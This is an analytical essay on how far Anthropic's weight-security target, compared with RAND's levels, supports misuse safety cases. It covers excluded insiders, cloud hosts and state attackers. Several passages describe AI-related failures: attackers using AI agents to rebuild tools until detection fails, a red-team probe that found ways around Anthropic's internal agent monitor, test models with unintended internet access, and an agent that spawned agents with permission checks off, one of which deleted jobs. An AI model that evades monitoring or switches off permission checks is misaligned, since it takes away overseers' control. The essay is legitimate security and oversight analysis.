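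In one case, a suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attacker also obtained more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic says campaigns like those in its report would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

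States benefit from AI too. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its hacking tools, and to alter and rebuild any detected tools until they went unnoticed. So individuals may be catching up with what states could do in 2024, but not with what states can do now.

These cases support only limited conclusions. Anthropic chose the most notable ones, saw only what happened on its own service, and had to estimate what the attackers could have done without AI. The victims were also much easier targets than a laboratory with SL3 security would be. Someone who can take customer records from a software company may not be able to get a huge file out of a closely monitored system. Defenders can also use AI, as Hugging Face did after its break-in.

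Even so, AI affects some columns of the OC table more than others. It can replace skilled people and shorten the work, but it cannot supply legal cover, access built up over decades, or an agent already employed at the target. The vectors that depend on these should therefore remain mostly out of reach for a lone hacker.

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues marked seven of the 38 vectors as likely to change very quickly: deceiving staff, guessing passwords and the five attacks specific to AI systems. They did not mark attacks on software with known flaws, but criminals described by Anthropic have since used AI to speed up those attacks. The list was therefore probably too short, and the scores for the lower classes of attacker are probably out of date.

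The definitions hold up better because they depend on whether an operation is "comparable to" a certain number of professionals, so one person whose AI agents do the work of ten experts can count as OC3. But that person might spend only $5,000, well within the OC2 budget, and have no major infrastructure. A single scale worked when people, money and access increased more or less together. When they no longer do, a developer has to look at the individual attack vectors instead of relying on the class.

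This matters most for developers that describe their security target in terms of kinds of people. Suppose a developer has SL2 security and assumes that lone individuals can't carry out operations above OC2. If AI agents let some individuals carry out OC3 operations, neither the developer's security nor its misuse argument still covers those people, even though nothing at the company has changed. The developer would find this out only if it kept checking what lone individuals can do.

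## Which attackers do developers say their weight security stops?

Anthropic intends its ASL-3 protections to stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies from stealing a model's weights. It doesn't expect them to stop a state that specifically targets Anthropic, or an employee who can get access to the machines that process the weights. Anthropic has barely changed these categories since May 2025, while its models have become much more capable. Other developers may aim to stop different attackers.

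Outsiders can learn from a published target what a company is aiming for. If the company also claims to have reached the target, it is judging its own work, so an independent check would be better evidence.

### The attackers inside and outside the target

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published when the company released Claude Opus 4, gives the fullest list of attackers a developer aims to stop. The list covers some state-sponsored attacks, such as the same malicious email sent to thousands of companies, but not attacks that a state-sponsored group designs specifically for Anthropic.

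In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says it believes that most attackers would find it difficult to steal the weights, "excluding sophisticated insiders and attackers with nation-state backing". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's second report, describes essentially the same exclusions in that report's appendix on weight security.

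| Date | Attackers Anthropic means to stop | Attackers it leaves out | Models that get the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, basic insiders, and states' untargeted attacks | State programmes that target Anthropic; about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing; sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use weapons of mass destruction; Opus 4 as a precaution |
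| February 2026 | Most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies; unsophisticated insiders | State programmes that target Anthropic; the same ten or so groups; sophisticated insiders | Models that could give meaningful help with a priority threat if an attacker had full access |
| August 2026, as the blogger describes it | Cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies | Sophisticated insiders; state attackers who can chain together new attacks on unknown software flaws | ASL-3 models |

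Anthropic's February report gives three different descriptions of the state attackers that its security target excludes. The main text excludes every attacker with nation-state backing. One appendix excludes only state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and another excludes only state attackers with abilities such as "novel zero-day attack chains", meaning new combinations of attacks that use flaws unknown to the software's maker. The mass email campaign is therefore outside the target in the main text but probably inside it in the appendices. A cautious safety case should rely on the main text, because the target described there covers the fewest attackers.

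Anthropic defines ASL-3 by these lists, not by one of RAND's levels. The closest level is probably SL3, but SL3 also covers insiders with access to the target, and Anthropic leaves some of them out. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

A state operation designed to target Anthropic would usually fall in OC4 or OC5, so the exclusion covers fairly common operations as well as very rare ones.

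The figure of about ten non-state groups may also be out of date. Anthropic gave it in May 2025 and repeated it in February 2026, before its September report on how much AI was strengthening individual attackers. If more groups now have state-level resources and can develop new attacks, the target excludes more groups than before, even though its wording hasn't changed. The target would still cover a group that gained the skill without the resources, but Anthropic may not have designed the protections for an attacker that skilled.

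The phrase "most attackers" is also a problem because most attackers aren't very capable. Suppose 1,000 groups would like to steal a model. The security covers 990 of them, and each of these has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding in a year. The other ten are excluded, and each has a 2% chance. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one covered group succeeds is about 1%, and the chance that at least one excluded group succeeds is about 18%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a developer could stop 99% of attackers and still leave most of the risk of theft. An estimate of *q*, the chance that novices obtain a stolen copy, therefore has to account for the excluded groups.

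### Why Anthropic leaves some attackers out

In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that it excluded targeted state programmes and the ten or so non-state groups because further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A state with its own weapons laboratories, for example, might gain almost nothing from a chatbot that helps beginners. If the model would not meaningfully help these attackers, a misuse safety case can leave them out of its estimate of direct misuse.

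However, this reason applies only to the thief's own use of the model. Testing how much the model helps state scientists would not show how likely a state is to steal it for other purposes and then lose control of the copy.

By February 2026 Anthropic had changed its explanation, writing that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This explanation is about the limits of Anthropic's defences, and it would be true whether or not the excluded attackers had anything to gain from the model.

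Both explanations can be correct. In the same report, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not yet help well-resourced groups produce novel chemical or biological weapons. It rated this risk as low, "but with substantial uncertainty", so the earlier reason still had some support for that model. A misuse safety case needs that reason, because a developer's inability to stop an attacker is not evidence that the attacker would do little harm.

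According to the blogger's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic now adds that no frontier AI developer, including itself, can keep out the excluded attackers. Its admission about its own security is fairly credible, because a company has little to gain from making it. Its claim about competitors is less credible, because Anthropic can't inspect their defences in detail and its own shortcomings look less serious if everyone shares them. Still, the claim fits the guess reported earlier that in 2025 most laboratories were only moving from SL2 to SL3.

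Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, the blogger writes, and gives three reasons:

- It is using new computing capacity from several providers, whose security is not equally mature. This gives attackers more places to attack.
- AI models are improving faster than defences, so motivated attackers become more sophisticated than the defences can reliably handle.
- Theft becomes more attractive as Anthropic closes the other ways of getting its models' abilities without safeguards. These measures include stricter checks on customers and defences against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one.

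The last of these matters most for the misuse argument because it means that better API safeguards could increase the chance of theft. In the earlier invented example, making the safeguards twice as good reduced the total risk from 1.98 to 1.49, assuming the chance of theft stayed at 2%. If the better safeguards raised that chance to 3%, the total would be 0.97 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 50, or about 1.99, which is no lower than before the improvement.

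Nobody has measured how strong this effect is. It may be small for novices, because someone who gives up on jailbreaking a chatbot usually can't steal the model's weights from Anthropic instead. The effect is more plausible for a rival company or a state that wants the model for its own work, and the stolen copy might later reach others. A developer that estimates safeguards and security separately would miss this effect.

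### Which models get this protection

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks. The version that took effect in July ties ASL-3 protections to a model's ability to help with chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for such models.

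Anthropic has applied ASL-3 before being sure that a model needed it. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the results. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as high, which was below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as its threshold for ASL-3. Every plan still contained critical failures. Anthropic nevertheless applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 because, across all its tests, it could not rule out that the model needed it. Participants with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high as the internet-only group, and Anthropic kept that model under the lighter ASL-2 protection.

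Participants in this trial used Claude with its safeguards removed, as someone who stole the weights could. But the trial tested planning over two days, and didn't measure how much a stolen copy would help someone through months of laboratory work.

Anthropic's safety argument for its ASL-2 models doesn't depend on keeping the weights secret. Anthropic believes these models would add little catastrophic risk even if attackers had full access to them. If that is right, it hardly matters for this kind of risk whether a criminal or a state steals the weights, so the safety case doesn't have to exclude any attackers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a widely used commercial model, was still in this group in February. The argument stops working once a model is capable enough to need ASL-3, and it then matters which attackers the safety case excludes.

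Weight security also matters for models that Anthropic offers to only a few customers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Claude Mythos 5 is available by invitation because tests before release showed a large advance in its ability to attack computer systems. The more widely available Claude Fable 5 has the same weights, but its classifiers block a wider range of requests. Limiting invitations reduces the number of people who can use the model without those extra classifiers. However, anyone who steals Fable 5's weights also has Mythos 5, so the invitation limit doesn't affect them.

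Weight security matters even more for an unreleased model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) discusses Model 2, a system somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic plans to use only internally. Members of the public can't jailbreak Model 2 because they have no access to it, so theft is one of the few ways an outsider could get hold of it. Yet the commentator describes Anthropic's weight security as "still stuck at ASL-3". If so, the company protects its most capable known model against the same classes of attackers as it did Opus 4 in 2025.

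The July policy also has a higher threshold, CB-2, for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs, could use the model in place of the few hundred specialists who can currently do this work. Anthropic promises protections for such a model that are at least as strong as ASL-3 and cover a wider range of uses. It does not promise to stop additional classes of thieves, although its industry-wide recommendations mention RAND's SL4.

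The reason Anthropic gave in 2025 for its exclusions is much harder to defend at CB-2, where the model by definition gives substantial help to a team with money and scientific training. A team with millions of dollars might also be able to pay for an OC3 operation. ASL-3 should stop most such groups, but it isn't designed to stop a team that has a state's support or recruits an employee with access to the weights, and that team would also gain a great deal from the model.

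Anthropic plans security beyond ASL-3. In its July policy, the company says it will complete "moonshot" projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers by the time its models can automate AI research. It set the first moonshot goal in May 2026, with a deadline at the end of September. In an entry dated 19 October 2026, Anthropic reports that it broadly achieved the substance of this goal by building a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security practices.

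The prototype could show which measures work and which slow researchers down too much, but it doesn't protect the weights of models customers use now. Until Anthropic moves its real systems to something similar, a safety case should use the ASL-3 exclusions.

### Does Anthropic's security meet the target?

Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". In February it made only the slightly weaker claim that theft would be difficult for most attackers. Neither statement comes with a probability, and neither do RAND's security levels.

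The main evidence that Anthropic gives in its February report is a list of ten security controls. They cover several stages of a theft:

| Stage of the theft | Controls that should interrupt it |
|---|---|
| Taking over an employee's computer | Only approved programs can run; only approved devices can connect to systems that hold weights |
| Using stolen login details | Staff need physical security keys; privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour; sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations |
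| Moving from a less sensitive system to the weights | Separate networks; a second employee has to approve access |
| Copying the weights out | Limits on the speed of outgoing data; blocks on storing weights outside the protected area |
| Any stage | Central records with automatic alerts for unusual activity |

These controls are sensible, and several would have to fail before an outside criminal could steal the file. A stolen password alone would be little use, for example, because the thief would also need the physical key and an approved device. But a list like this doesn't show how consistently a company applies each control. In May 2025 Anthropic described its limits on outgoing data as preliminary, and it was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them.

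Exceptions to these controls could matter a great deal, because a thief needs only one. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic redacted caveats about six of the ten controls without saying which six. In February it had marked a redaction on only one of the controls, the rule about a second employee's approval. Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, since publishing the weak points would help attackers, but outsiders can't tell how far to rely on the controls.

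Outsiders also have less to check than they did in 2025, when ASL-3 came with a list of specific requirements as well as a general goal. One requirement was for security staff to make up 5–10% of the workforce, and Anthropic reported 5.2%. Anthropic later dropped the fixed lists because it found them too rigid, though it kept the goal. This may have improved its security, since rigid lists can make a company spend effort on measures that no longer help. But an auditor can count security staff much more easily than judge whether a company is "highly protected".

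By May 2025, third parties had audited the initial design of Anthropic's ASL-3 security controls and suggested improvements that Anthropic called important but didn't describe. An audit of a design can find missing defences, but it can't show that the finished system works.

Anthropic also held several general security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. For SOC 2 Type 2, an auditor checks whether a company's controls worked properly over a period of time. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. These certifications make it less likely that a company has neglected the basics, but they aren't specific to model weights. Anthropic says it had to extend such frameworks to deal with the particular risks to weights, and a general certification doesn't show that those extensions work.

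The most relevant evidence would come from the penetration testers Anthropic hires to simulate attacks. If a team with the skill and budget of a criminal syndicate spent several months trying to copy the weights and failed, that would directly support the ASL-3 claim, especially if an independent body chose the team and published a summary. Anthropic says it uses such testers to confirm its safeguards work and to find weaknesses, but its 2025 account includes no results.

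A more informative test examined a related system, the AI that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents inside the company. In February and March 2026, a staff member of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks looking for ways around this monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. thezvi adds that none was as severe as the weaknesses Anthropic already knew about. This is only partly reassuring, because it means the company was running the system with more serious known problems. The test also did not examine whether thieves could reach the weights.

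The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent group that helps oversee Anthropic, has the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it, as the same commentator points out. Under the July policy, Anthropic aims to have outsiders review its risk reports, and it plans a review by at least one independent expert once its models can automate AI research. A reviewer with access to the redacted passages could at least say whether the hidden caveats undermine the ASL-3 claim. The terms of the review would determine whether the reviewer could also test the controls.

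Recent mistakes show why Anthropic's confidence in its security isn't enough. Thezvi writes that its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during tests, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records. These were test environments, not the systems that hold the weights, which may have much stricter network controls. But for some time Anthropic wrongly believed that it had isolated the tests.

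*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes another incident, on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task there. Old instructions caused the agent to start more agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic thinks the deletion was an accident, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely prevent a repeat. Staff discovered the unmonitored agents only because of the damage, which someone secretly copying the weights would have good reason to avoid causing.

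## Are insiders and cloud providers inside the bound?

Most of the controls on Anthropic's list are meant to keep outsiders from reaching the weights. An employee who works with the weights has already passed several of these controls, and a technician in a rented data centre may have physical access to the machines that run the model. Anthropic's security target excludes some of these people, but a public dispute in 2025 showed that it was unclear which ones.

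### What access can replace

In Anthropic's 2025 account of ASL-3, a thief first breaks into a device or account, then extends that access to the weights, and finally copies them out. A criminal group needs skilled people, tools and perhaps months of work for the first two phases, but an engineer whose job involves the weights may complete both in an ordinary working day without spending anything.

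RAND's classes rank attackers mostly by people, time and money, yet OC3 sensibly puts a lone insider next to groups of ten professionals. A system that stops a well-funded group of outsiders should also stop a poorer group of the same kind, but this reasoning doesn't extend to insiders. A system that stops ten professional hackers may still fail against one engineer on the inside, because it may stop the hackers in a phase of the attack that the engineer skips.

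Access to the weights doesn't make stealing them easy. The rule requiring a second person's approval and the limits on outgoing data apply to employees too, and permission to use the weights expires automatically. But a developer has to test such measures against people who start with access, because a failed attack from outside is little evidence that the measures would stop an insider.

### The footnote that changed in May 2025

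In March 2025, Anthropic's policy listed "internal employees" among the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. In a footnote, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk", except from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May it changed the footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Eight days later it activated ASL-3 with Claude Opus 4.

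Anthropic's term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because it refers to access, not skill. An insider is sophisticated if they have standing access to the systems that handle the weights or may request temporary access. This includes a junior researcher who knows nothing about hacking, if their job allows them to request access. All other insiders are basic, even a skilled hacker in the accounts department.

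| Insider | Before 14 May 2025 | After 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No access to systems that process weights, acting alone | Covered | Covered |
| Can request access, acting for money | Covered, if part of "most insider risk" | Excluded |
| No access, working for a state | Covered unless "highly sophisticated" | Excluded |
| Has access, highly skilled, working for a state | Excluded | Excluded |

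Anthropic (2026), in its public log of policy changes, calls this a "minor revision". Whether it was minor depends mostly on how many people can request access, which the footnote doesn't specify. The description is fair if only a handful of engineers can, but if most of the technical staff can, the change excluded most of the employees who were in a position to steal the weights.

At the end of the policy, Anthropic explained the change. The weapons threshold for ASL-3 is mainly about large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this, and that the relatively few employees capable of theft did not significantly affect the risk. ASL-3 security also applied to models able to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. With those models, Anthropic was worried mainly about the AI sabotaging the company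 from inside, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

The comparison with jailbreaks may well have been right in May 2025, because anyone can look for a jailbreak and post it online, while few people can steal the weights. But the comparison doesn't show that the risk from theft was small. It also becomes less reassuring as safeguards improve, because theft then accounts for a larger share of the remaining risk.

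The argument from the small number of employees is weaker, because a single employee who published the weights could make an unguarded model available to anyone able to run it and to their customers. Anthropic's report on ASL-3, published later that month, acknowledges that stolen weights would give attackers the "persistent and unfettered access" that its threat model is about.

Anthropic's reason for excluding states, that the model shouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm, doesn't justify excluding insiders. The ASL-3 threshold concerns people with basic technical training, which many of the engineers who can request access probably have. The model could therefore help some of the insiders whom the security target leaves out.

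The policy's summary is also broader than the footnote, describing ASL-3 security as making the company "highly protected against non-state attackers". An engineer who steals the weights for money is a non-state attacker, so a safety case that relied on the summary would overstate which attackers the security covers.

The timing suggests that Anthropic may have found it couldn't meet the old wording, but doesn't prove it. A company about to apply a standard for the first time has good reason to reread it and fix what seems excessive. The old promise to deal with "most insider risk" was also so vague that an outsider would have struggled to tell whether Anthropic had kept it. For a misuse argument, it matters more that the adversary bound shrank without any change in the model or in the people who might steal it.

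### Could a cloud host be the thief?

Anthropic rents much of its computing power. Its models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also develop AI models of their own. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that this arrangement broke the policy ("RSP" is the Responsible Scaling Policy). The post appeared on the forum LessWrong on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude. The argument has four steps:

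1. The policy promises strong protection against "corporate espionage teams". It excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, but Habryka thinks the cloud companies don't fit that description, partly because a host wouldn't need new attacks on unknown software flaws.
2. Judging by the regions where customers can use Claude, copies of the weights are in many ordinary data centres.
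3. If a senior executive at a host approved a theft, the host's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could probably interfere with the records of who had been near them.
4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights without great difficulty. Anthropic has itself published a paper on what would make this harder, and most of its recommendations are not yet standard practice in data centres.

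The second and fourth steps are inferences from public information. Habryka hadn't inspected the data centres, and Anthropic may have arrangements with its hosts that it can't discuss. The first step is stronger because it is based on the policy's text, and the policy also requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the standard in a partner's environment.

Habryka guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable espionage team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt at such a theft worth the risk within a year. Even if these guesses are right, the second figure can't serve as *q*, the chance that novices obtain a stolen copy, because the attempt might fail, and a company that stole a rival's model would have strong reasons to keep the copy secret.

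Anthropic requires its partners to have security controls equivalent to its own, including protection against insiders and both approval and records of access. These should restrain a technician acting alone, but they are much less useful if the partner itself steals the weights, because its own managers may run the approvals and keep the records. Anthropic's 2025 report lists attacks on cloud providers among the ways to reach the weights, but it treats the provider as the victim of another attacker.

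### What Anthropic's staff replied

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company applies ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments and had made no exceptions for cloud providers. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant no host could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. If so, he said, Anthropic would be keeping its commitment. By Habryka's account, Clinton then replied that the May update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

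Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, who later led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, also said that the May update put this kind of attack out of scope. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft until AI was far more capable. He thought that the main danger from models at this level came from individuals and small groups of terrorists, and that security that kept out most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain it.

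Habryka objected to the word "insider". He had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some security background, and none outside Anthropic had thought the word included another company's staff. Karnofsky pointed to a US government definition of insider threats that seemed to support his broader reading. One participant searched RAND's report and found that the word almost always meant employees there, though one phrase gave employees only as an example.

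The choice of reading could greatly change how many people are excluded. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had expected 50 to 100. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of attempting a theft, and that each attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one successful theft in a year would then be about 0.15% with 75 such people and about 5% with 2,500.

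Karnofsky disputed the larger estimate. He had understood "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorised access to the weights, and he didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had that access. The footnote instead refers to access to the *systems* that process weights, and he wasn't sure why. He regarded a host's employees as in scope if they could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said this wasn't his decision and he didn't know all the details.

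If everyone who can reach the machines counts as a sophisticated insider, Anthropic's policy doesn't commit it to protecting the weights from them, and Habryka's complaint fails by definition. Under Karnofsky's narrower definition, the policy does commit Anthropic to protecting the weights from most of a cloud provider's staff, so Anthropic needs evidence that its protections work against them.

Another commenter offered some evidence of this kind, citing Amazon's Nitro system, which is designed so that no Amazon employee, however senior, can read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that undermined Amazon's claims. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. The review makes theft by an ordinary administrator less plausible, but it is weaker evidence about a team that can take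 the machine apart with its employer's approval. It also covers only one of the three hosts.

The discussion ended without agreement on whether Anthropic was meeting its commitment. Habryka had proposed three ways to fix the wording, in order of preference: explicitly exclude the major cloud providers, use a word other than "insider" for the people Anthropic meant to exclude, or at least define "insider" clearly. Any of these changes would make the target easier to use in a safety case, even the first, which would openly weaken it. Karnofsky said he would argue for a clarification or revision in the next version.

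Anthropic's February 2026 risk report again excluded "sophisticated insiders", so the phrase still matters. The status of hosts also matters more than it did in 2025, because the company is using more computing capacity from several providers.

### Equal budgets on different sides of the bound

Suppose two people each have $20,000, a biology degree and an interest in making a weapon. Neither is a skilled hacker. One has no connection to the developer, and the other is an engineer there who can request access to the weights. The probabilities below are invented, and each is conditional on the thief having completed the earlier phases.

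| Phase | Outsider | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Get into a first device or account | 10% | Already done |
| Reach the weights | 5% | 50%, because a second person must approve |
| Copy them out unnoticed | 20% | 20% |
| Whole theft | 0.1% | 10% |

The engineer is 100 times as likely to succeed with the same money. Anthropic's footnote puts the outsider inside the security target, but not the engineer. A misuse safety case about people with basic scientific training would normally put both in one adversary class, and a test of the API safeguards might show that neither could get much help from the developer's service. That conclusion would not hold for the engineer, and it would hold for the outsider only if nobody passed on a stolen copy of the weights.

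The outsider could also offer the $20,000 to the engineer. Anthropic's 2025 policy excludes state programmes that work through a compromised insider, but doesn't mention criminals who do the same. If a bribed engineer counts as a sophisticated insider, the promise to stop organised crime doesn't cover bribery, which is one of the better options criminals have. RAND's experts thought an OC3 operation would probably win the cooperation of staff at an average technology company. A similar question arises when an outsider uses a stolen or hijacked employee account, though it seems natural to still count that person as an outsider.

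A single ranking can't describe such attackers, because one may have more money and another more access. A security target therefore must state both for each group it covers. For the people and companies closest to the weights, it should specify at least the following points.

| Group | What the target should specify |
|---|---|
| Employees | Which kinds of access put a person out of scope, and roughly how many people have them; whether the target covers two employees working together, since a rule requiring a second person's approval mainly stops one acting alone |
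| Contractors | Whether the same access rules apply to them as to employees |
| Hosts | Whether the target covers individual staff, and separately whether it covers a theft that the host's management approves; whether the answer is the same at every host |
| Vendors | Whether the target covers suppliers whose software or equipment can reach the weights, both as thieves and as a way in for somebody else |
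| Outsiders who recruit or impersonate any of these | Whether they count as outsiders or as insiders |

A developer doesn't have to cover all these groups, and may be unable to cover some. It can still reduce the number of people it excludes, such as by giving fewer employees the right to request access or by keeping its most dangerous models off hosts it can't check. If it publishes roughly how many people it excludes, a safety case can include them in its estimate of *q* even though the security target leaves them out.

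## How far do deployment claims reach beyond the security target?

Anthropic's security target excludes states that specifically target the company and engineers who can access the weights. The company's conclusions about misuse may still be true of these attackers, but they need other support, such as evidence that the attackers would gain little from the model. Comparing each published conclusion with the security behind it shows where that support is missing.

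Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, lists four capability thresholds in a table. One concerns sabotage by the AI itself. For the other three, Anthropic recommends that developers argue convincingly that the model would not significantly raise the chance of certain people causing a catastrophe, whether "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Product surfaces are the ways customers reach a model, such as an app or an API. Because the claim covers both routes, a developer can't make this argument just by testing its API safeguards.

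The combined claim appears in a column of recommendations for the whole industry. A separate column lists what Anthropic itself expects to do regardless of other companies. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations if other companies don't, because if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

| Threshold | Whom the combined claim covers | Security recommended for the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
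|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1: help with known weapons | Individual users and relatively small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Maintain or improve ASL-3; Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation |
| CB-2: help with novel weapons | Threat actors, even well-resourced and well-staffed ones | Roughly SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use |
| Automated research and development | All users, including those backed by top-tier states | Roughly SL4 | Ambitious security research, and logs of all critical AI development |

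### Individuals and small teams

At CB-1, the deployment claim reaches little beyond the security target, because few individuals or small teams with basic scientific training could break into an AI company, and ASL-3 security should stop most of those who try. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

One gap concerns an engineer who can request access to the weights. The claim covers this engineer, who is an individual, but the security target doesn't.

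The other gap depends on how one reads the claim, which refers to "their" usage of product surfaces but doesn't say who commits the "theft". The natural reading includes a novice who uses a copy that somebody else stole. Precautions against opportunistic theft can't support the claim on that reading. Anthropic's example of such a precaution is central control over third-party applications and software updates. This helps against an attacker who happens to find a vulnerable program on an employee's laptop, but much less against a state that has planned the theft for a year, and whose stolen copy could also end up with novices.

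If the claim covers only novices who steal the weights themselves, it fits the security target well, except for insiders. But it leaves out novices who get a copy from someone else, so it can't be used as an upper limit on the total harm novices might do with the model.

### Well-resourced teams

For CB-2, the recommended security fits the claim. RAND expects SL4 to stop most OC4 operations, which can cost up to $10 million. The weapons teams Anthropic is considering have millions of dollars but would need to spend much of it on the weapon, so SL4 should stop most of them. Anthropic adds that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible system of governance.

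Anthropic's own plan doesn't match this recommendation. It applies protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3 to more kinds of use, which could mean classifiers that block a wider range of biology questions. That would make it harder to get help through the API but not to steal the weights. ASL-3 is closest to SL3, a level below the recommendation. For CB-1, Anthropic says it expects to meet the industry recommendation, but it doesn't say so here.

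Zvi, who also wrote about Model 2, criticised this arrangement when it first appeared in February. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic presents the recommendations as what it would take to keep everyone safe, so anything less from Anthropic would be insufficient "by construction".

This objection is correct for a safety case. A developer can't carry out the weaker plan and then claim the conclusion that it thinks requires the stronger one. The plan could still be the best choice if the world would be in more danger with Anthropic out of the race. But that is an argument about competitors and benefits, and it doesn't show any limit on what someone could do with stolen weights.

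There is also a gap between CB-1 and CB-2. thezvi worries that the CB-2 threshold, which Anthropic narrowed this year to models that can replace scarce specialists, leaves out other ways a model could help. A model that saved a well-funded team two years of work but couldn't replace its leading specialist would fall below CB-2. The combined claim would then cover only individuals and small teams, and Anthropic's recommendations would not call for an argument about the well-funded team, which benefited most.

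### Users backed by top-tier states

The recommendation for automated research and development covers every user and team, including those backed by the strongest states, but it suggests security of only about SL4. On RAND's scale, SL4 is meant to withstand the standard operations of leading states, and SL5 their top-priority ones. A state might well mount a top-priority operation to steal a model that could automate AI research, so the suggested security falls short of what the claim requires.

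Anthropic partly deals with this by leaving some attackers out. If a credible industry-wide safety regime existed, it writes, those subject to it "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". If the most capable states were all in such a regime, SL4 might be enough against everyone else. But the claim would then depend on those states complying, which someone would have to verify. Without such a regime, SL4 supports a claim about most ordinary state operations, and the claim should be limited to those.

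The claim also covers malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access", and Anthropic wants controls that could restrain even a company's chief executive. ASL-3 excludes anyone who can even request access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour. This would help catch such insiders, but not necessarily in time, because they only need to copy the weights once.

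On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not by itself appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

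The policy allows for a decision of this kind. One way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to observe or expect AI progress at twice the normal rate, probably because of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that the company's models crossed the threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. So reaching the threshold is not itself evidence of high risk, but it triggers the recommendation that names top-tier states.

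Anthropic doesn't have to follow that recommendation in every case. If it is clearly in the lead and has good evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it has promised to delay development until it has a strong argument for safety. It also aims to follow the recommendations when it is confident that other developers are too. If a less careful rival is close behind, neither condition holds, and Anthropic can continue with security that it considers too weak for the industry as a whole.

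At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one until January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Holding back a release keeps a model from the public but doesn't protect its weights from theft. To guard against theft, the company has set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. These environments may well stop attackers whom ASL-3 security would not. Before a safety case can rely on them to do so, Anthropic needs to state which attackers they are designed to stop and show that they work.

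### The ratings in the Risk Reports

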